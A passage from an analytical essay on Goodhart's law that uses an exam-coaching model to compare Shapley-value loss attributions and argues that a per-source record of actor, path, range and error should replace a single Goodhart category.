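- The shares add up to the total.
- Players who always make the same difference get equal shares.
- A player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- The shares for a sum of two results are the sums of the shares for each.

Two analysts who accept these conditions and the same list of players will agree that coaching's share is 0.24, and neither can favour a cause by choosing the order.

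The second condition, symmetry, gives every order equal weight. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) cites a theorem that replacing symmetry with a weaker condition leaves a family of rules, one for each way of weighting the orders. For the school, these rules can give coaching any share from 0.18 to 0.30.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that causal knowledge can justify unequal weights. They trained a neural network to predict income from census data. Under equal weights, sex accounted for a fairly small share of the network's accuracy. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before features that these can influence, such as education and marital status, sex accounted for the largest share. Their approach doesn't help with the exam, because noise and coaching do not influence each other. Time doesn't settle the order either, because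 the exam was imprecise before anyone sold coaching for it, but each applicant buys coaching before having good or bad luck on the day. These two orders give 0.18 and 0.30.

The list of players matters too. Mei and Lin (2026), who apply the Shapley value to banks' loss forecasts in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, warn that an allocation is only as informative as its definition of the players. Suppose two agencies each coach a quarter of the applicants, and the exam has no noise. The first agency to open causes the school a loss of 0.59. The second reduces the loss to 0.30, because coached applicants now compete mostly with one another. The Shapley value assigns each agency a loss of 0.15, although neither changes the loss by 0.15 in either order.

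Every combination of causes must also describe a situation that could occur. Mei and Lin require this of their intermediate forecasts. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, quote an objection that averages of this kind unrealistically assume one risk factor disappears while the others stay the same.

The objection is stronger when one of the causes is a person's response to a rule. Coaching raises an applicant's chance of a place by 9.3 percentage points in the noisy exam and would raise it by 9.9 points without noise, so removing the noise would make coaching slightly more attractive. If more than half the applicants then bought it, the loss from coaching would be below the 0.30 in the table. Budhathoki and colleagues assume that one mechanism can change without affecting the others, and they explicitly exclude adversarial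 changes.

The school also can't use the shares to decide what to do next. Noise has more than twice the share of coaching, but the school can't remove all the noise. If it averages two exams with independent noise, and coaching adds 2 points to both, the average V of those admitted rises from 1.28 to 1.46. Banning coaching has the same effect. Ferguson and O'Connell recommend sequential figures for this kind of decision, because these figures measure what one more change would achieve after the changes already made.

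### Two names for the same two points

The averages are amounts, and they don't classify the sources. A defender of exclusivity can therefore accept everything about the order of removal and still hold that each *source* has one label. On this view, the noise is regressional and the coaching is adversarial, whatever their sizes. This is a good reply to the problem of order, because both sources are present in either order, and we can know that applicants bought coaching without knowing its exact share.

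The reply fails if coaching itself has two labels. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses almost exactly this situation as its example of adversarial failure, in which someone uses a metric to choose between people, who "learn what metric you use and game that metric". But coaching, like the recruit's lie about his height, also fits its model of causal failure. It also passes Garrabrant's test for causal failure, because the loss from coaching disappears if the school selects from applicants who had high scores before anyone could buy coaching.

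Coaching is a normal cobra effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) treat as both adversarial and causal. They add that such an effect can occur through any of their three causal routes, so the double label isn't limited to metric manipulation.

Coaching arguably has a third label. The total error, N + C, is independent of learning, so coaching is also regressional if that term covers all independent error. Coaching isn't extremal by the criterion of direction, because in the noisy exam each extra point of score predicts 0.25 to 0.5 more points of learning, whether the score is low or high.

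The model specifies who bought coaching, why they bought it, what it changed and how the errors are distributed, so none of these labels depends on a missing fact. An analyst who wants only one label has to add a rule, for example that "causal" applies only to the regulator's own actions. The label would then depend on who acted, even if the scores came out the same, as with the teacher who changes grades.

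### Four answers in place of one label

An analyst could replace the single label with a record of the properties the types were meant to capture. For each source of error, the analyst would note who acted, how the proxy rose, in what range the problem occurs and what kind of error resulted.

| Question | Exam noise | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The school, by selecting | Applicants, in response to the rule |
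| By what path? | Selection of scores that were already too high | A change to the score that bypasses learning |
| In what range? | All scores | All scores |
| With what error? | Normal, independent of learning | 0 or 2 points, independent of learning |

The answers in a column can all be true together, so "applicants acted" and "the change bypassed learning" can both describe coaching, and neither has to be chosen as its real type. The 2025 typology already separated what is wrong with a causal model from why it is wrong, and this record also separates the actor from the error.

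Exclusivity still holds within each row, where it is easier to defend. In this model, a given 2 points either came from an applicant's action or did not, and an error either is or isn't independent of learning. If an action is shared, the record can list more than one actor.

Separate answers also lead to separate predictions about remedies. A second exam would reduce the noise, which is independent from one exam to the next, but not the effect of the coaching. An unannounced switch to an exam the coaches had not prepared for would remove the effect of the coaching, because applicants were responding to the rule, but it would leave the noise. The label "adversarial" alone suggests switching the exam but doesn't indicate whether adding a second one would help.

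The drawback is that an analyst has more to establish. A real school sees only the scores. To describe the error, it needs a better measure of learning for at least some applicants. To describe the path, it needs to know whether the course teaches nothing, which it could find out by giving the course to a random group and testing them on material the course doesn't cover. To establish who acted and why, it needs to know whether applicants bought the course because of the admission rule or would have bought it anyway.

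Measuring the sizes as well takes more work, because k causes give 2ᵏ combinations to compare. In *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026), a medical analysis with seven groups of events requires 128 combinations.

Some answers would still depend on choices that aren't specified in the model. The range of a problem depends on what counts as ordinary experience, and its path depends on which variables the diagram includes, as with the nail factory. The record makes these choices easier to see, but two analysts could still fill in a row differently.

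It also leaves the case without a short name. If a teacher warns colleagues about "adversarial Goodhart", they will know to look for someone gaming the exam. The full record for coaching would be "applicants, responding to the admission rule, added a fixed amount to their scores without learning more, at every level of ability". This is more accurate, but few people would remember it or use it to search for similar cases.
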